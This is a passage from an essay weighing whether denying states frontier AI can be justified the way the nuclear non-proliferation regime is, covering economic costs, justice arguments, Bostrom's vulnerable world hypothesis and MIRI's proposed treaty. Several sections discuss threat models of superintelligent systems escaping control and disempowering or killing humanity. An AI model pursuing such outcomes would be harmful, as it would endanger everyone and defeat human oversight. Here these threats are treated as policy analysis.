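2. A state without nuclear weapons loses one military option. It can still raise an army, join an alliance and build power stations.
3. A state without frontier AI may fall behind in medicine, science, industry, administration and defence, all at the same time.
4. The cost of denial is therefore much higher for frontier AI than for nuclear weapons.
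5. A reason that justifies imposing a small loss may be too weak to justify imposing a large one.
6. So even if it is right to bar states from nuclear weapons, it does not follow that it is right to bar them from frontier AI.

The argument leaves open whether denying AI is wrong. Suppose we could measure all harms on a single scale, and the NPT prevented 100 units of harm while causing 10. An AI treaty that prevented the same 100 units while causing 300 would be unjustified. But if both treaties prevented 10,000 units, the AI treaty could cause thirty times as much harm as the NPT and still prevent far more than it caused. Defenders of the NPT think it prevents more harm than it causes, but they rarely say how much more. To show that denying AI is wrong, a critic would have to show that the extra harm is larger than that difference.

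Some governments would dispute the second step. Losing one military option is a small matter for Sweden, but a Ukrainian could reasonably reply that this option mattered most. The comparison in the fourth step therefore applies to typical excluded states. Most of the NPT's non-nuclear members have no enemy that threatens their existence, but all of them have hospitals that could use AI.

### Generality and degrees of capability

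Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who study military technology, support the second and third steps in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025). They accept that splitting the atom has peaceful uses, but the bomb matters most in world politics, and nuclear power provides less than 10 per cent of the world's energy. AI has applications across the whole economy, and they expect the most common to be commercial, followed by military uses other than weapons, such as software that helps officers make decisions. They respond to the fear that AI will teach amateurs to build weapons of mass destruction by arguing that having more physics PhDs also makes it easier for a country to acquire such weapons, yet nobody regulates doctorates as weapons.

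The comparison with doctorates is only partly convincing. A physicist takes years to train and nobody can copy one, while anyone who has a model's weights can copy them in hours. Horowitz and Kahn also wrote in June 2025, when they were unsure whether this danger was real and before the flaw-finding Anthropic model that Patel mentioned to Huang. But evidence that AI is more dangerous than they thought does not weaken the third step of the argument, because it does not make AI less useful.

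Horowitz and Kahn also argue that nuclear weapons have all-or-nothing value, because even an old, crude bomb transforms a country's position. That is why Israel and the United States attacked Iran's nuclear sites at Natanz and Fordow in June 2025. The value of AI, like that of electricity or combustion engines, varies continuously with how well the technology performs.

This difference partly weakens the argument about cost. If the value of AI rises by degrees, a country limited to last year's models loses only what the current ones add. Horowitz and Kahn themselves suggest that openly available models slightly behind the frontier may be good enough for most business purposes. But the gain in security is also a matter of degree, because keeping Brazil a year behind in AI prevents only part of whatever danger Brazilian AI would pose, while denying it the bomb stops it from becoming a nuclear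 power at all.

Continuous value also makes it harder for a state to know what it is giving up. A government that renounced the bomb in 1970 gave up roughly what it does without today, whereas one that had renounced frontier AI in 2023 would have had in mind much weaker systems than the ones it would now lack. The NPT's defenders appeal to the consent of its members, but consent is a weaker justification when members cannot tell what they are giving up.

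Horowitz and Kahn make one exception for superintelligence, which might give whoever built it first a lasting advantage, in which case AI would have all-or-nothing value as well. They regard superintelligence as an ambiguous and unproven idea. If they are wrong, the security case for restricting AI becomes more like the nuclear one, but the excluded states also stand to lose much more.

Finally, they object that AI has no ingredient that governments can withhold as easily as plutonium. Smugglers get advanced chips into China, other manufacturers will eventually catch up, and better algorithms reduce the number of chips a developer needs. This objection is mainly about whether denial would work, but it also affects whom denial would harm. Universities and hospitals buy their equipment openly, so a poorly enforced embargo would probably hurt them more than it would hurt a weapons laboratory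 that pays smugglers.

Horowitz and Kahn want governments to put their effort into standards bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization. They object that nuclear-style schemes are impractical, not that denial wrongs anyone, so the moral premises in the first and fifth steps have to come from elsewhere.

### Deep and broad technologies

In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) make the comparison more precise by distinguishing the depth of a technology's effects (how radically it changes a given field) from their breadth (how many fields it changes). Nuclear weapons had deep but narrow effects, since they revolutionised warfare but changed few other sectors. Early information technology had broad but shallow effects. It spread through most of the economy but raised productivity only mildly, which led the economist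 Robert Solow to joke that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Emery-Xu and colleagues think the effects of frontier AI will probably be both deep and broad.

A technology's effect on national output is the proportional gain in the sectors it affects multiplied by those sectors' share of the economy. To use invented figures, a technology that doubles output in a sector making up 2 per cent of the economy adds 2 per cent to national output, and one that raises output by a tenth across 60 per cent of the economy adds 6 per cent. One that doubles output across that 60 per cent adds 60 per cent, so a country denied it would lose far more than a country denied either of the others. This calculation leaves out security, where the bomb has its main effect, and real estimates for AI are much disputed.

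Emery-Xu and colleagues take nonproliferation seriously as an option, but they concede an important point to its critics. They expect the excluded states to bear significant economic costs and to protest unless someone compensates them. Their NPT+ would compensate them with help with economic development and access to the models' services, but they think there is "probably no way to avoid" stratification if only some nations control the technology.

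### The missing substitute

Emery-Xu and colleagues also looked for cases in which major powers had agreed to restrict the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. They went through arms control treaties since the middle of the nineteenth century and found no clear example. The apparent exceptions fall away on inspection:

- The great powers banned biological weapons in 1972, but those weapons were liable to harm the side that used them, and nuclear weapons already did the job better. British analysts thought that germs would add a "negligible" deterrent to the hydrogen bomb. The treaty had no provisions for verification, and the Soviet Union violated it.
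- The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 prohibited placing nuclear weapons in space, which the superpowers had largely lost interest in doing.
- The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences that did not yet work well. The United States withdrew once they looked more promising.

This reasoning may be circular. Historians can usually find reasons why a weapon that states gave up was not very useful, so the absence of counterexamples may partly reflect how people describe abandoned weapons. The pattern is still suggestive, but it concerns only major powers. Smaller states have given up powerful weapons, which Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute to the protection that major powers offered them in return.

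American protection can substitute, though imperfectly, for a Japanese bomb, but it cannot replace AI in a hospital or a chemistry laboratory. The closest substitute for building frontier models is access to someone else's, which works well for many purposes. A doctor, for example, can use a model to read scans without owning it.

But the owner can withdraw access. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on 1 July that the department had allowed the models to return. The interruption was short, but according to *From Atoms for Peace to AI for Allies* (2026), a commentary in Pakistan's Express Tribune, such controls had never before reached commercial models already in use around the world. The commentary compares American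 AI policy to Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 offer to share civil nuclear technology under American supervision. Pakistan later came under American sanctions over its nuclear programme and learned that its access to the expertise had been temporary.

The comparison arguably understates the grievance. Pakistan was trying to build a bomb, so its own conduct gave suppliers a reason to cut it off. A foreign university that lost access to Fable 5 in June had done nothing to provoke the cutoff.

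### Three arguments from justice

A large loss is easier to condemn if the people who suffer it had a claim to what they lost. The Cairo Review's *Silicon Borders* gives three reasons to think that those denied AI have such a claim. The essay uses its title to mean a dominant power's unilateral restrictions on trade in AI infrastructure, which includes chips, data, models and the services that deliver them.

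One reason is fairness in trade. The philosopher Aaron James holds that trade is a cooperative practice that ought to offer fair gains to everyone who takes part. Strict patent and copyright rules may be fair among rich countries but unfair to poor ones, which lose the chance of such gains. Restrictions on AI infrastructure could be unfair in the same way, even when they target China, because they also affect developing countries that were already at a disadvantage.

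Another consideration is coercion. Laura Valentini argues that global economic arrangements coerce people, and that beyond some point this coercion is incompatible with equal respect for them. On this view, the United States and the companies that control access to models must be able to justify their restrictions to everyone subject to them.

The essay's last reason, interdependence, comes from the political theorist Charles Beitz. When economies depend deeply on one another, the distribution of resources essential to economic life becomes a matter of justice between nations. Computing power and AI models are becoming as necessary as energy or water, so they should be distributed fairly.

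Two of these arguments have little force against the NPT's ban on bombs, because nobody trades nuclear weapons for mutual gain and no economy needs them as an input. The argument from coercion applies to both cases, since the nuclear powers also use threats and sanctions to enforce nonproliferation. But it applies more directly to American chip controls, because they are not based on a treaty. Shivam Kumar, an Indian law student, makes this point in Völkerrechtsblog's *Rationed Intelligence* (2026). In January 2025 the American government issued a rule that sorted countries into three tiers. It gave 18 allies unrestricted access to advanced chips, denied nearly all access to 23 countries under arms embargoes, and set quotas for everyone else. Until the Trump administration rescinded the rule that May, a country in the middle tier could not contest its place in any international forum and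 had no right to an explanation or an appeal.

An obvious weakness of the argument from interdependence is that people made chips and models, at great expense, and a maker usually has some claim to decide who gets the product. Beitz was originally concerned with natural resources such as oil, and part of the case for sharing oil is that nobody made it. Sahebi and Formosa (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Global Justice*, offer material for a reply. Much of the mining and low-paid labour behind AI takes place in low- and middle-income countries, which bear the environmental damage and the strain on workers and may then miss out on the benefits. A country that helped to make the product has a claim that does not depend on chips being a natural resource. This reply is weaker for the many excluded states that supply neither minerals nor labour.

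The Cairo Review essay also considers the national security argument that restrictions may stop hostile governments from using AI for weapons or codebreaking, and that a lead of a few years may give American companies time to develop AI safely. The essay replies that export controls often fail, and that justice may be a strict requirement, which governments must not simply weigh against security. If that were right, the first of the six steps would be too generous to the restricting states, because no benefit could make up for an unjust loss. The strict view would also condemn the NPT wherever it treats a state unjustly, however many lives the treaty saved, which few people would accept. The essay does not apply this view in its recommendations, which ask powerful states to limit their controls to truly strategic technologies.

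### The purpose of having the thing

A government that wants nuclear weapons wants to be able to threaten mass killing. Its ultimate aim may be survival, and it may hope never to carry out the threat, but the weapons protect it through that threat. Governments may want frontier AI for cancer research, tax collection and translation. Some also want it for worse purposes, and Emery-Xu and colleagues expect future dictatorships to use automated surveillance. Still, most of what most countries would do with frontier AI threatens nobody.

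How much a loss counts morally depends partly on what the thing was wanted for. If the police take a gun from a man who wants it to frighten his neighbours, they owe him nothing for the lost opportunity. If they take a farmer's rifle because rifles are dangerous, he has lost something he was entitled to use, and they may owe him compensation. Opponents of deterrence such as Kenny would treat an excluded state's loss of nuclear threats like the first man's loss. Kavka, who thought deterrence could be justified, would give it some weight. On either view, the loss of a medical technology counts in full. AI and the bomb would therefore differ morally even if the excluded states valued them equally.

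The people who bear the loss also differ. A government that goes without the bomb mostly gives up power over other governments. If a country goes without advanced medicine, the loss falls on patients, who may have had no say in what their government wanted the technology for.

A technology developed for good purposes can still be dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe how Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company that develops drugs to cure diseases, used AI to search for toxic molecules. Within hours it had found 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX and many that the software predicted would be far more poisonous. A state that built frontier AI for its hospitals could still harm people if thieves stole the model's weights or the state lost control of the system.

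An excluded state's innocence affects what the restricting states owe it. Philosophers of self-defence commonly hold that one may do more harm to a culpable attacker than to someone who endangers others blamelessly. If Indonesia's having frontier AI would endanger the rest of the world, that could justify stopping Indonesia from having it. But Indonesia's innocence would be a reason to choose the least harmful way of stopping it and to compensate it for the loss, and a would-be blackmailer could demand neither.

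### Losses that wrong nobody

The size of a loss does not by itself show that anyone has done wrong. A patient may die for lack of a kidney donor, but a stranger who keeps both of his kidneys has not wronged her. A company that invents a better process may ruin its competitors without owing them anything. Similarly, the United States might say that it has no duty to supply Brazil with the world's most valuable technology just because Brazil would benefit greatly. Kumar, who dislikes the present controls, accepts that sovereign states have a recognised right to decide what leaves their territory and that international law limits that right only modestly.

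The strength of this answer depends on what the restricting state does. Declining to sell one's own goods is easy to defend, but American controls go further. Under the Foreign Direct Product Rule, the United States claims the power to block the sale of a chip made in Taiwan if the manufacturer used American design software or equipment, even when no American company takes part in the sale. Foreign companies obey because disobedience could cut them off from the American market. In such a case, the United States is a third party preventing a sale that both the buyer and the seller want.

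Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement raises a similar problem, even though each participant would restrict only its own exports. A customer refused by one shop can go to another, but if every shop in town agrees to refuse him, together they prevent him from buying bread. Since the participants would control the supply of advanced chips, their joint refusal is hard to describe as merely declining to help. A treaty that forbade states from training frontier models on chips they already owned would be an even clearer case of prevention.

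The distinction between preventing and declining to help answers much of the objection. People do not have to justify every failure to benefit others, but they normally have to justify interfering with them, and more harmful interference needs a stronger justification. The objection therefore has most force against treaties and controls on third parties, and much less against a company that does not want to sell.

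### Being forbidden and being unable

Many excluded states could not build frontier AI even if everyone allowed it, so a ban on building it would seem to deprive a country like Malawi of nothing it now has. The Cairo Review essay puts the cost of developing GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at over $100 million including research, and expects the cost of a frontier model to pass $1 billion by 2027. Oxford Internet Institute research cited by Deloitte found that only 34 countries host any public AI computing facilities, that only 24 of those have access to enough power for training, and that American and Chinese companies manage 90 per cent of the world's AI computing. Emery-Xu and colleagues say economies of scale already leave small nations at the mercy of larger ones, whether or not international law also distinguishes between them.

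The harm a prohibition does to an excluded state is the difference between the state's future with the prohibition and its future without it. That difference may be small for Malawi for a long time, but probably not for India. Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* that after the American action against Fable 5, Indians debated whether to build their own models, and some proposed a fund of $5 billion a year. That may not be enough, but a country that merely lacks the means can raise money, train engineers, or pool its resources with its neighbours, as the Cairo Review essay recommends for the Middle East and North Africa. A country under a prohibition is not allowed to do any of this, however rich it becomes. Deloitte expects the share of AI computing managed outside the United States and China to double from 10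 per cent by 2030, so this is likely to matter to more countries.

Being denied something also differs from lacking it, even when the consequences are the same. If a government confiscates the passport of a man too poor to travel, he misses no trips, but he still has a complaint. The government has claimed authority over him, and he can demand to know why. Kumar's objections to the American tiers are largely of this kind. They would hold even for a country that had no plans to buy chips, because another state had ranked it without giving reasons or hearing its case.

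The complaint about unequal status is real, but it applies to nuclear weapons as well as to AI. Most of the states that signed the NPT could never have built a nuclear weapon, and the treaty still gave them a lower status. If the insult alone made an unequal regime wrong, the nuclear regime would be wrong too. The disanalogy must come from what the excluded states would otherwise have done with the technology.

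Poverty can also result from what other countries do. Sahebi and Formosa cite an estimate that rich countries drained $242 trillion from low- and middle-income countries between 1990 and 2015 by appropriating their labour and resources. The figure depends on pricing poor countries' labour and materials at rich countries' rates, which many economists would reject. But if the states that impose a ban are even partly responsible for other countries' inability to build frontier AI, they are badly placed to use it as an excuse.

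The poorest countries, which figure most in appeals to global justice, would lose least from a rule that only stopped them from building frontier models. Countries like India and Brazil, which could plausibly build them or come close, have the strongest complaint against such a rule. Poor countries have more to fear from controls that restrict ordinary use. The American rules of November 2026 may do this, since Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, describes much closer scrutiny of sales to third-party data centres, where a country that owns no advanced chips would have to rent them. Even then, the loss depends on what a country could do with the access. A clinic without electricity will get little out of any model, and the Cairo Review essay concedes that prosperity comes mainly from good domestic institutions.

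## The argument that catastrophic potential outweighs the difference

A ban on building frontier AI could be right even if everything in the argument from cost is true. The ban might deprive Indians of a great deal of medicine, science and income, but letting every country build such systems might create a serious chance of killing nearly everyone alive, including Indians. People who reason this way can grant that AI is far more useful than the bomb, but they think the difference matters little because people can't benefit from AI if it kills them.

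### Recoverable and irreversible losses

A country that goes without a useful technology for a while can usually catch up later, but an extinct population cannot. Suppose, with invented figures, that an economy would grow by 5 per cent a year with frontier AI and 2 per cent without it, and that a ban lasts twenty years. When the ban ends, the economy is 44 per cent smaller than it would have been, which is a huge loss. But if growth then rises to 5 per cent, the country reaches every later level of income about twelve years later than it would have without the ban.

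In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues make a similar distinction among the dangers of AI. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with current methods to kill everyone. They think humanity could probably survive mass unemployment, AI-assisted wars, engineered pandemics and automated police states. They worry more about systems capable enough to disempower humanity permanently, which could cause extinction on purpose or as a side effect of pursuing other goals.

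Irreversibility is a better argument for delay than for a permanent ban, because a permanent ban would also make the lost growth permanent. Most advocates ask for delay. Scher and colleagues want a halt that might last decades, and Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a proposal from the AI Futures Project, a research nonprofit, to delay superintelligence until 2040.

However, even if a country later makes up its lost growth, this does not help people who died during the ban from diseases that AI would have cured. Both policies may therefore lead to deaths that cannot be reversed. Extinction would still be far worse, because it would kill these patients along with everyone else and leave no later generations.

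### Danger to people who never agreed to it

A man who keeps explosive solvents in a hut on his own land mostly risks his own life. If he keeps them in the basement of a block of flats, his neighbours are entitled to stop him, even if he uses them to make a valuable medicine, because they never agreed to the danger. Nye used the same reasoning to explain why outsiders may object to a North Korean or Iranian bomb. It would apply with more force to AI if an accident in one laboratory could kill people everywhere. Finke thinks AI development endangers all of humanity, and therefore expects signatories to press other states to join an agreement.

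People impose small risks on one another all the time without asking. Most societies let drivers endanger pedestrians and aircraft endanger the people beneath them, because the risks are small and nearly everyone benefits from roads and air travel. The lack of consent is therefore an objection to frontier AI only if the risk is large. Scher and colleagues think it is, citing collections of expert opinion in which many put the chance of extinction at around 10 per cent. They point out that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people.

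### Bostrom's vulnerable world

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), generalises the argument to technologies nobody has yet invented. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones are moderately harmful or have mixed effects. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn a black ball so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck, and it cannot put a ball back after drawing it.

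According to Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns, or reliably cooperate with each other when vital security interests are at stake. People's motives also vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population (about 1.2 billion people today) or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

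Bostrom's main example is a world in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Few things are more useful than these materials, yet Bostrom thinks that after a few cities had been destroyed, governments could probably find the political will to ban glass production, seize batteries and punish possession harshly. The same reasoning applies to Huang's remark that one might as well restrict electricity. If electricity let any resentful person destroy a city, governments would try to restrict it, and few people would object that electricity is a general-purpose technology. Huang's reply therefore succeeds only if AI is not that dangerous, which is the point in dispute.

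A technology can also be a black ball if it gives powerful states a reason to take terrible risks, even if it does not make mass destruction easy. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, but calculations showed that it would not. Bostrom imagines that the calculations had left a 1 per cent chance of ignition, and that resolving the doubt would have taken ten more years of study. The leaders of the Manhattan Project would have wanted to wait, but might have gone ahead for fear that Hitler would not wait. The race for superintelligence resembles this case, since each competitor can reason that a more reckless one will build it anyway.

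Bostrom also considers dangers to which many people each contribute a little, such as global warming. He imagines an action that saves each person who takes it a small fraction of their annual income, but devastates civilisation if half the world takes it. He suspects that a saving of less than 1 per cent might tempt that many people. Economic value therefore makes voluntary restraint harder. The usefulness of AI, which critics of AI nonproliferation treat as a reason against a binding rule, is also a reason to doubt that anything weaker would work.

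Bostrom thinks stopping technology in general would itself amount to an existential catastrophe, so he would instead slow down the most dangerous technologies and speed up those that protect against them. For example, he would discourage research on enriching uranium with lasers, because slightly cheaper nuclear power could hardly compensate for making bombs easier to build. Frontier AI is a much harder case, because its benefits may be enormous. Bostrom does not say whether avoiding devastation is worth the intrusive policing and strong global governance it might require, only that the case for them grows roughly in proportion to the probability that the vulnerable world hypothesis is true.

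Bostrom is more definite about uncooperative states. If a single misuse of some biological technology could kill billions, and one country refused to monitor its citizens because it valued their privacy, he would call that country "a delinquent member of the international community", however well it governed itself otherwise. A peaceful state with good reasons for wanting frontier AI could be in the same position. Its innocence would affect how others should treat it, but would not give it a right to endanger them.

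### Proposals that bind everyone and proposals that bind some

Hendrycks and colleagues think that comparing AI to electricity or the printing press understates the danger to national security. They prefer to compare it to nuclear, chemical and biological technology. In their view, a state that rushed to build superintelligence would threaten all the others whether or not it kept control of the system. Losing control would endanger everyone, and keeping it might make the state as overwhelming as "the Conquistadors were to the Aztecs".

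This reasoning applies to an American project as much as to a Chinese one, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to sabotage either one. Their nonproliferation policy, however, covers only rogue actors, and they want the West to stay at the forefront of AI. That may be a reasonable aim for an American strategist, but the danger of extinction does not support it.

Belfield goes further towards an exemption. Along with the chip agreement, he suggests that the United States and its allies train frontier models in a joint project with private companies. Other countries could still qualify for chips, but the allies would run the leading project. Belfield argues that this would be safer and more legitimate than leaving it to large technology companies or a single nation. That may be true, but it only compares possible builders, and a government that thought nobody could build such systems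 safely would reject them all.

In *The Coalition* (2025), MIRI proposes to block dangerous development "by anyone, anywhere", including superpowers and international corporations, and contrasts this with the plan of Hendrycks and colleagues. The reason is partly practical. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone would gain around six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a joint pause with China would probably gain a couple of years before someone else did.

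MIRI's *Summary* (2026) sets out the current draft, which would prohibit training runs of more than 10²⁴ computing operations and require monitoring of those above 10²². Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times the upper limit. Any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to move to a monitored facility. The draft would also restrict research, because better algorithms have been cutting the computation needed for a given level of capability by a factor of three each year. After five more years at that rate, developers could do under the cap what had previously taken 243 times as much computation. The draft would leave existing models in use and permit narrow applications such as medical diagnosis.

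Malawi would face the same limits as the United States and China but have less say in them. Those two countries would initially be the only members of the Executive Council, which decides unanimously and can veto changes, and both would have to approve every monitored training run anywhere. Scher and colleagues explain that this reflects "underlying geopolitical realities". Those realities may explain why other arrangements are unlikely without making this one fair.

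States that stayed out would fare much worse. In a separate post, MIRI proposes denying them chips, blocking imports of their AI services, and using sanctions and sabotage if they moved towards superintelligence. The draft also permits targeted military action as a last resort. Without advanced chips, these states could not run the best existing models at a competitive cost. Poorer countries that joined could expect technical help, help with costs, and access to supervised computing. This resembles the NPT's bargain, except that states would lose far more by refusing it.

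Whether countries can catch up later also depends on which countries the ban covers. If every country stops, the ban need not widen the gap between rich and poor, but if only some stop, the others move further ahead. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that superintelligence could give one state complete and lasting dominance. If they are right, countries that held back while others built it might never catch up. The argument from irreversibility would then count against denying superintelligence to only some countries.

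### When restriction would serve poorer countries

In *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024) argue that poor countries may suffer most from future systems that can do economically valuable work at least as well as people. They describe six dangers: economic decline, deadlier wars, more durable dictatorship, manipulation, the subordination of local cultures and mass death. Critics of restriction usually discuss only the benefits these countries would lose.

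The economic danger is that countries with cheap labour could lose that advantage. Companies in rich countries might use AI to do the telemarketing and computing work they now send abroad, and later use robots to bring back manufacturing. The danger of war is greater where wars are already common. Africa had more than 50 conflicts between non-state groups in 2017, and foreign powers that now supply drones to factions in such conflicts could also supply AI weapons. Weak courts and regulators would make it harder to stop a government from using AI against its opponents.

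Abungu and colleagues also doubt that poor countries could protect themselves through their own laws. People can get round a national block on a model with a virtual private network, and the data centres that run it may be in another country. They argue that mass death in the Global South would be "particularly unjust" if it came from technology that rich countries had developed mainly for their own benefit. A restriction could therefore serve the people of an excluded state, even if it limited what that state could build.

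Most of these dangers, though, come from what richer countries build. Forbidding Kenya to train frontier models while American companies carried on would not save Kenyan call centres or keep AI weapons out of neighbouring wars. A limit on everyone might do both, but it would not remove the danger entirely, since MIRI's treaty would leave existing models in use and some of them can already replace workers. Abungu and colleagues do not estimate how likely each of their predictions is, and they do not propose a ban. They want governments in the Global South to form coalitions and influence AI development while it is under way. If those countries have the most to fear, they also have a strong claim to help write the rules, a role that MIRI's two-member council would not give them.

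### Whether catastrophe overrides fairness

Extinction would be worse than unfairness, but that does not make every unfair measure against it permissible. One way to justify such a measure is by expected value. On this approach, a policy's benefit is the number of people a catastrophe would kill multiplied by how much the policy lowers the probability of that catastrophe, and the policy should go ahead if this benefit outweighs its drawbacks. With 8 billion people alive, lowering the probability of extinction by one percentage point would save 80 million lives on average.

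McLaughlin (2024), in *Existential Risk, Climate Change, and Nonideal Justice*, traces academic work on existential risk to a form of utilitarianism that emphasises the vast number of people who might live in the future. If that number is 100 trillion, reducing the chance of extinction by one in a million saves 100 million lives on average. On these figures, almost any injustice would be justified if it made extinction very slightly less likely. The calculation also ignores how costs are distributed, so it would favour imposing the whole cost on the world's poorest people if that were slightly cheaper.

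A defender of this argument can give extra weight to losses that fall on the poor, and can leave future people out of the calculation because 80 million lives are already a great many. These changes avoid the most extreme conclusions. They also make the answer depend on how much a restriction lowers the risk, and on how many deaths from disease or other catastrophes AI would have prevented.

A different version of the argument starts from rights. Threshold deontology holds that a government may not violate someone's rights merely to produce somewhat better results, but may override them when the alternative is bad enough. Walzer's doctrine of supreme emergency has this structure. Bostrom reasons in a similar way when he sets his standard of devastation at a level of harm that he thought would outweigh reasonable objections to drastic measures. He suggests that people who distrust government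 surveillance would presumably accept much more of it if nothing else could prevent the occasional destruction of whole regions.

It is a weak objection that any threshold is arbitrary. Nobody can explain why rights should give way at 15 per cent of the world's population and not at 14, but a speed limit is arbitrary in the same way, and driving slowly still differs from driving dangerously fast. Uncertainty is a more serious problem. Extinction is above any plausible threshold, but a one in a billion chance of it surely isn't enough to set rights aside. If supporters multiply the harm by its probability, they are back to something like expected value. If they add a minimum probability, they need to show that the risk from AI exceeds it. Walzer's rule has a similar condition, and Bass's worry that governments would misuse it applies to AI as well.

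Overriding a right, even justifiably, leaves some obligations in place. If the authorities flood a farm to save a city downstream, they still owe the farmer compensation, and they may not flood a second farm for convenience. An excluded state would therefore keep its claims to compensation and to the mildest effective restriction, even above the threshold. MIRI accepts that great expense is justifiable against an imminent existential threat, and notes that US spending on the Second World War peaked at more than 40 per cent of annual output. But Americans were spending their own money, and it is harder to justify imposing a cost like that on someone else.

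Both versions of the argument let security outweigh fairness at some point. The Cairo Review essay "Silicon Borders" would rule this out if claims of justice are strict. It compares current AI policy to the years after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when governments weighed civil liberties against security. It warns that a sense of crisis clouds judgment and that governments later put emergency powers to other uses.

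The best reply is that the people in danger have claims of justice too. Someone who faces a serious risk of death from another country's experiment, without having agreed to it, can object as a matter of right. If governments refuse to balance, they have no way to decide between her claim and that of an Indian engineer who wants to build a model. The essay concedes that governments cannot entirely dismiss security concerns. Its warning is still useful because it limits which reasons can compete with a claim of justice, allowing the danger of mass death but excluding an American lead in the chip market. The essay also sensibly asks governments to check whether their security measures are really protectionism.

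In practice the conflict may be smaller than it looks. McLaughlin points out that philosophers of climate justice rarely discuss extinction, because their theories already assume that the world must keep warming below some acceptable limit. They mostly argue about who should bear the burden of staying under it. Governments could treat AI similarly, by agreeing on a limit for everyone and then dividing the burdens and benefits fairly. McLaughlin also thinks the assumption looks doubtful, since most countries are not doing their share to limit warming. An AI treaty could have the same problem.

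### Restriction without exemption

None of these versions explains why the countries that impose a restriction should be free to ignore it. If the danger is that nobody knows how to control a superintelligent system, the builder's nationality makes no difference. Defenders of the NPT answered the same problem by pointing to the danger from additional nuclear states.

That answer helps less with loss of control. Suppose each state that built superintelligence had an independent 10 per cent chance of causing extinction. With five builders, the total chance would be 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent. Excluding four of them would reduce it to 10 per cent, but that remaining risk is the one Scher and colleagues call unacceptable. The argument for exclusion is stronger when the danger comes from theft, terrorism or war, because the number of holders matters more there and their identities may matter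 too.

One might give four reasons for an exemption. The exempt state might be much more careful than the others, or its lead might give it time to solve the safety problem. It might need advanced AI to detect and stop violations, much as Bostrom imagines a global authority keeping some nuclear weapons in case anyone cheated. Or the leading powers might refuse to sign anything that bound them. The first three are claims about what would make the world safer, and each needs its own evidence. The last explains why a weaker state might tolerate an exemption, but the leading powers could not use it to justify their own exemption, since their refusal creates the problem.

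Bostrom's hypothesis leaves open whether an argument from catastrophe leads to equal restraint or to the rule of a single country, which depends on the argument's other premises. He observes that, as far as the hypothesis goes, one superpower could prevent devastation by becoming dominant enough to impose a solution on everyone else in an emergency, even if some of its means were not fully legitimate. He does not recommend this.

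The danger alone is not enough to justify even a universal ban. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) finds that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book on which MIRI's treaty builds, argues much less fully that a treaty is the best remedy and that governments need one now than it does for the danger. Scher and colleagues do give reasons for acting early. As time passes, chips spread and secret facilities become more likely. Once someone has trained a system that could cause a catastrophe merely by running, governments would also have to control how people use AI, and the excluded states would lose much more.

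## What states lose without the bomb and without frontier AI

Critics of AI nonproliferation say that a state loses little by going without the bomb and a great deal by going without frontier AI. The first half is true of most states, though Ukraine may be an exception. The second half is harder to judge, because forecasts of what AI will add to growth range from almost nothing to a new industrial revolution, and few economists separate what a country gains by using AI from what it gains by building it.

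### What it costs to go without the bomb

Only nine states have nuclear weapons. Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear policy at the funder Longview Philanthropy, argues in Asterisk that this is mainly because the others decided against them. From the 1950s, about a dozen countries seriously considered or pursued the bomb, with Sweden, Canada and Australia among the first. About two dozen countries still keep part of the capability they would need to build one. South Africa built six warheads and then dismantled them.

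These governments decided against the bomb under pressure, so their decisions are weak evidence that they lost little by going without it. The United States protected allies on condition that they gave up their nuclear ambitions, and the Soviet Union suppressed those of its own allies. Export controls, sanctions and the threat of air strikes made a weapons programme slower and riskier for everyone else. Their decisions show that the bomb was worth less to them than the sacrifices and risks of getting it, which other states had deliberately increased.

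Going without nuclear weapons also saves money. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons estimated that the nine nuclear-armed states spent about $100 billion on their arsenals in 2024, and that the United States accounted for more than half of it. Britain spent about $10 billion and Pakistan about $1 billion, each around 0.3 per cent of national output. Pakistan's figure is partly guesswork, because its government publishes no nuclear budget. Starting a programme can be a heavier burden than maintaining one. Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, who launched Pakistan's, said his people would "eat grass or leaves" if they had to. Still, the saving is modest for most countries, and some of them spend part of it on stronger conventional forces.

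States do not need the bomb to benefit from nuclear energy. Reactors supply about 9 per cent of the world's electricity and about half that share of its total energy. Around thirty countries run power reactors, and most of them have no nuclear weapons. Slovakia, which has none, gets well over half of its electricity from reactors, a much larger share than the United States, Russia or China. Some states without nuclear weapons also give up enrichment and reprocessing, the steps in making or recycling nuclear fuel that can also yield material for bombs. They can normally buy the fuel instead, although this makes them dependent on whoever sells it.

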